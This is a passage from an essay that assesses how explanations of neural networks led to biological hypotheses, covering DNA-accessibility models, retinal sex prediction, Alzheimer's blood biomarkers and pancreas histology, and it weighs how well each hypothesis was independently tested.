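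Evidence for the mechanism came from further experiments. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds selectively dissipate the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that cells need to produce energy. The rationale consists of atoms and bonds and does not represent the membrane, so nobody could have inferred this mechanism from it.

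### DNA sequences and the enzymes that cut them

Whether a gene is active depends partly on the DNA around it. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short patterns in this DNA, known as motifs. Much of the DNA also winds around clusters of protein to form nucleosomes, where other proteins can't reach it as easily. Biologists train neural networks to predict what a laboratory assay will measure at each position, such as how accessible the DNA is, from the sequence alone. They then use explanations of the networks to look for motifs.

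Most explanations give each base, or letter of the DNA, a single score for its effect on a whole stretch of measurements. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) score the effect on each position separately. Their method, PISA, calculates a Shapley value for every pair of input base and output position. This value measures how "this base here affects the readout at that base over there", in the words of *PISA*, part of the documentation for their software, BPReveal.

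A single score would miss a motif that lowers predicted accessibility by 6 at its own position and raises it by 3 on either side, because the total effect is zero. McAnany and colleagues found a similar pattern in predictions for fruit fly embryos, where repeats of the DNA letters CA produced a narrow dip in accessibility with a slight rise around it. When they replaced 712 of these repeats with random letters in the computer, the dip flattened but the predicted total hardly changed. This confirms that PISA described the network correctly, but the effect had not been tested by altering the DNA of flies.

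The method also showed how far a motif's effect extends. In mouse stem cells, the motif for the proteins Oct4 and Sox2 affected predictions over about 150 bases, while the motif for Nanog had only a local effect. PISA gave the same result for 800 instances of each motif. Biologists already knew that Oct4 and Sox2 can remove nucleosomes and that Nanog needs DNA that is already open. This agreement is a reason to trust the method, but it adds nothing to what was known about the proteins.

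PISA was most useful for revealing an experimental bias unrelated to gene regulation. To map nucleosomes, researchers use an enzyme called MNase to digest the DNA between them, then sequence the remaining fragments. MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, so a network trained on these fragments learns the enzyme's cutting bias as well as the positions of the nucleosomes. A biologist who assumed that the most influential bases position nucleosomes would have made the same kind of mistake as someone who took the markers on chest X-rays for signs of disease, even though the explanation described the network correctly.

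In a PISA heatmap, with input bases along one axis and output positions along the other, enzyme preferences appear along the diagonal because they act close to the cut. McAnany and colleagues used this pattern to remove the effects of those preferences. Each nucleosome produces a fragment with two ends, and the researchers assumed that a sequence that positions the nucleosome affects both ends in matching ways, whereas the enzyme's preferences affect each end separately. They shifted the values for the two ends 179 bases relative to each other to cancel most of the nucleosome signal and isolate the enzyme's. They trained a second network on the result and used it to correct the first.

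To test the corrected network, the researchers searched for changes to a yeast promoter, the stretch of DNA where a gene's activity begins, that it predicted would move the promoter's nucleosomes. They then made the changes in living yeast. The original manuscript described one successful experiment, according to the published *Peer Review File* (2026), and a reviewer asked whether the researchers had tried other designs. The revised paper reports three altered strains, two of which matched the predictions. In the third, the network had wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. The researchers also designed a fourth strain but failed to make it.

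Changing the DNA of living yeast is a real intervention, so the two successes support causal claims about those particular changes. As the researchers told the reviewers, the experiment tests the network, not PISA, which made the corrected network possible.

The same reviewer also questioned a claim about the whole genome. McAnany and colleagues had used the network to find "barriers" that stop the effects of motifs from spreading along the DNA, and reported that these often contain binding sites for the proteins Abf1 and Reb1. The reviewer called this circular, since biologists already knew that both proteins hold nucleosomes in place and the network must have learned this from the data. In reply, the researchers showed that most barriers were not near a known motif or a measured binding site for these proteins. Many instead contained several weak runs of the letter A. This is a more interesting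 hypothesis, and biologists could test it by removing such runs from yeast. A separate technique had found boundaries between regions of folded DNA, and half of these lay within 87 bases of a predicted barrier. This evidence is weaker if the barriers are closely spaced, because many boundaries would then have one nearby by chance.

### Sex differences in the retina

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), they trained the network on 1,779,020 images and it had an AUC of 0.97, whereas ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

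Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated Poplin's result. Two other groups then published networks for the same task: Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, and Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*. Betzler's group used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults in Singapore. The prediction therefore does not seem to be a quirk of Poplin's data.

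Poplin's heatmaps mainly highlighted the blood vessels, the macula at the centre of vision and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They showed which parts of the eye the network used, but not which features of those parts. For example, the heatmap would look the same whether men's vessels were longer, wider or more branched than women's.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to recognise sex from retinal photographs and used its heatmaps to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They then measured these features in photographs from a separate dataset, where nine differed significantly between the sexes. When they measured those nine in another new dataset, five differed again. In male eyes, the vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points,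 and covered more of the upper outer retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

If all 14 hypotheses had been false and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, an average of only 0.035 hypotheses (14 × 0.05 × 0.05) would have passed both rounds, so chance is a poor explanation of the result. But counting five discoveries may overstate the result, because an eye with longer visible vessels will usually also have more branches and more area covered by vessels.

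Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy at recognising sex rose from chance to well above it. This shows that people can use the features, which few studies of explanations test, but it doesn't show why the features differ between men and women. For example, men's eyes are longer on average, and a camera with a fixed angle of view captures a larger area of a longer eye, which alone could make the vessels in the picture look more extensive.

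Researchers can also find sex differences in the retina without a network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier study of young adults that combined known measurements, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. A simple regression on these measurements had an AUC of 0.779, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 for two deep networks on other datasets. The gap suggests that the networks use something these measurements miss, although the populations also differed. The regression study found that female retinas had higher green and blue intensities, which fits the darker area that Delavari and colleagues found in male eyes.

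The 2025 study extended the approach to patients with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's vessels. Its network recognised sex at least as well as earlier networks trained on small datasets, even though it used fewer images. The researchers suggest that the disease may add differences between the sexes that healthy eyes lack. This is only a how-possibly explanation so far, since the studies also differed in their networks and images. Training the same network on equal numbers of healthy and diseased eyes from the same clinics would allow a fairer comparison.

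### DNA fragments in the blood of Alzheimer's patients

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in these fragments. They examined Pleiades, a network with seven billion parameters that the company Prima Mente had trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, a chemical modification that affects how cells use their DNA. Prima Mente had added a classifier to detect Alzheimer's and trained it on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

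The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Simple probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the network's inner activity, but this did not show which one the classifier used. So they trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all were strongly correlated with fragment length.

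Single autoencoder features are often unstable, but the conclusion about length is less fragile than a claim about one feature, because nine features point to the same quantity and the probes found it independently.

The team also arranged the network's representations of fragments by length, which produced a U-shaped curve, and compared its bends with known biology. The DNA wound around a nucleosome is 147 bases long, or 167 with the short stretch that links it to the next. The comparison is hard to interpret because one passage reports the lowest curvature near 167 bases, while another reports peaks at 147 and 167. If both high and low curvature can count as a sign of biological importance, the comparison is a weak test.

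A better test was whether fragment length could detect the disease without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features for only 81 people. With so many candidates, some will separate patients from controls by chance. The team resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 features that were selected in at least 90 of the samples. This removes features that depend on a few individuals, but it can keep a pattern that holds across the whole group by chance.

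They therefore tested a simple logistic regression with these 11 features on 25 people from another study, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They also built models in the same way from two types of feature that earlier studies had proposed, and from all three types combined.

| Features in the model | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
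| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The design is good because it compares the hypothesis from the explanation with hypotheses from the literature, but 25 people are too few for a clear answer. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to excellent, and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation. The data suggest that length carries information about the disease in both groups, but they don't establish that it is the better marker.

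The combined model did no better than chance on a dataset of people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire's researchers see this as a sign that the marker could be specific to Alzheimer's. It could also mean that the model does not transfer well to data from another source. Testing it on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients from the same clinic would distinguish between these two explanations.

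The researchers acknowledge that fragment length may be related to a confounder or to data collection. For instance, blood cells can break down and release DNA if a sample sits too long before processing. If staff handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers in both studies, the association would appear in both even if fragment length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. Even if the association is genuine, it does not show whether the disease changes how DNA breaks apart or which cells die.

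### Diabetes in pancreas tissue

Pathologists can't reliably tell from a slice of pancreas whether a person had type 2 diabetes. Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, trained networks to do this with tissue from 100 people who were having pancreatic surgery at two German hospitals, 35 of whom had type 2 diabetes. The researchers used stains that mark different kinds of cell to make eight images for each donor. Six showed one marker each, and two fluorescence images showed several at once.

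Researchers trained the networks on images from 75 donors and tested them on images from the other 25. The best network had an AUC of 0.956. Its input images had markers for nerve fibres and two types of hormone-producing cell, but not for insulin, which marks the beta cells that doctors consider central to the disease.

To explain the networks, Klein and colleagues first used attention scores to find the patches of tissue that received the most weight, then used methods such as Integrated Gradients to find the important pixels within them. These methods repeatedly highlighted islets (the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones), fat cells and connective tissue. To measure these structures, the team trained another network to outline them. Other researchers can measure and compare the area of connective tissue, which they can't do with a bright patch on a heatmap.

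They then used a regression to relate the measurements to diabetes, adjusting for age, sex, body mass index and other pancreatic disease. In the images with one marker each, an increase of one standard deviation in connective tissue was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of diabetes (p < 0.001). Larger clusters of fat cells were associated with 1.3 times the odds (p = 0.035), and donors with diabetes tended to have fat cells closer to their islets (p = 0.007). Their islets were also smaller in a simple comparison, but this association was not significant in the regression (p = 0.216).

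These p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Klein and colleagues measured the traits in the same 100 donors whose images they used to develop and explain the networks. A network trained to separate these donors tends to focus on tissue that happens to differ between them, so measuring that tissue later is likely to show a difference even if the difference would not appear in other people.

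The regression also counts each of the 100 donors six times, for a total of 600 observations. It adjusts for stain and hospital but lists no term for the donor, and six images of one person's pancreas are less informative than images of six people. If the six images gave identical information, the correct standard errors would be √6, or about 2.4, times as large, and the p-value for connective tissue would rise to about 0.08. The correct p-value is probably between the reported one and 0.08. The distance between islets and fat cells is close to the extreme case, because the researchers calculated it only from the insulin images. With one measurement per donor, its p-value would be about 0.28.

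The fluorescence images gave only one set of measurements per donor. In that analysis, age, body mass index and chronic pancreatitis were significantly associated with diabetes, but none of the tissue traits was. Klein and colleagues plausibly attribute the lack of association with tissue traits to the analysis's lower sensitivity. They also found that donors with fewer and larger islets in these images secreted less insulin.

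The attention scores are also difficult to interpret. For the stain that marks fat cells, the networks gave fat higher scores in donors without diabetes when they used the single-marker images, but gave the stain higher scores in donors with diabetes when they used the fluorescence images. Klein and colleagues conclude from the scores and the regressions that fat cells are important in the disease. If opposite patterns can support the same conclusion, the attention scores add little to the direct measurements.

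Klein and colleagues also propose that the nerves of the pancreas play a central role, because the stain for nerve fibres led to the most accurate predictions. But the protein this stain marks is also present at lower levels in islet cells, so they can't tell whether the networks used nerves, islets or both. Oh and Jin cite this study as an example of using explanations to learn about a phenomenon, which they think requires outside evidence. As outside evidence on the nerves, Klein and colleagues cite earlier reports that islets in type 2 diabetes contain more nerve fibres of one kind, but they leave open whether such changes affect hormone secretion.

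The study still identifies traits worth testing for a link to diabetes. Earlier research had linked the disease to connective tissue and fat in the pancreas, which makes those associations more believable. A fair test would be to measure the same traits in new donors without retraining any model. But even a clear result would not show whether the traits contribute to diabetes or result from it.

### What each test supports

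The cases differ less in how sophisticated their explanations were than in what the researchers did afterwards.

| Case | Source of the hypothesis | Independent test | Strongest justified claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Pieces of molecules that the networks scored as active on their own | 283 compounds in the laboratory, then infected mice | Cause: compounds in the class act against the bacteria. Separate experiments support a mechanism. |
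| DNA sequences | Effects of single bases on each predicted position | Three altered yeast strains, two of which matched the predictions | Cause, for particular changes to the DNA. The general claims about motifs are hypotheses. |
| Retina | 14 differences suggested by heatmaps | Measurements in two new sets of photographs, where five differences held up | Association between sex and visible features |
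| Alzheimer's disease | Nine internal features correlated with fragment length | 25 people from another study | Tentative association |
| Pancreas | Tissue that received high attention | None in new donors | Candidate associations |

The most detailed explanations did not lead to the strongest claims. Goodfire's team examined the internal workings of a large network, while Wong and colleagues only needed to know which pieces of a molecule scored well. Wong's group could then test a compound directly on bacteria. Researchers cannot assign people a different fragment length or sex, so they need large samples and careful comparisons, or experiments on cells and animals, to study the effects of either.

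### How many hypotheses fail

Researchers published all five cases because something in them worked. If they seldom publish explanations that led nowhere, readers cannot tell from the published papers whether these five successes came from ten attempts or a thousand.

The exchange about the yeast strains shows how easily this happens. The original manuscript described only one design, which succeeded. The final version also reports a wrong prediction, because a reviewer asked about other attempts.

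Evidence from related fields gives reasons for caution but does not measure how often hypotheses from model explanations fail. *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* (Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan, 2026) reports that in traditional drug development, about 90% of candidate molecules fail before or during phase 1 human trials because they are toxic or don't work well enough. A compound can fail for these reasons even if the hypothesis about how it kills bacteria was correct. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* (Ng, Masarone and colleagues, 2023) warns that machine learning tends to overfit, so a marker found in a small group of patients may not work in others. This warning applies directly to the Alzheimer's and pancreas studies.

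The study by Delavari and colleagues comes closest to measuring the rate, because they listed all 14 hypotheses before testing them and reported what happened to each group. Five of the 14 (36%) survived two rounds of testing. That is encouraging, but it comes from one network and one organ, and sex affects so many parts of the body that hypotheses about it may succeed unusually often. The figure also doesn't show how much the heatmaps helped, because ophthalmologists who proposed 14 differences without seeing heatmaps might also have got five right.

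A research group could compare hypotheses drawn from explanations, from experts and from a random choice among measurable features. It would register the full list in advance, then test every hypothesis on the same new data without knowing its source. Goodfire's comparison of fragment length with methylation was a small step in this direction, with one hypothesis from an explanation and two from the literature.
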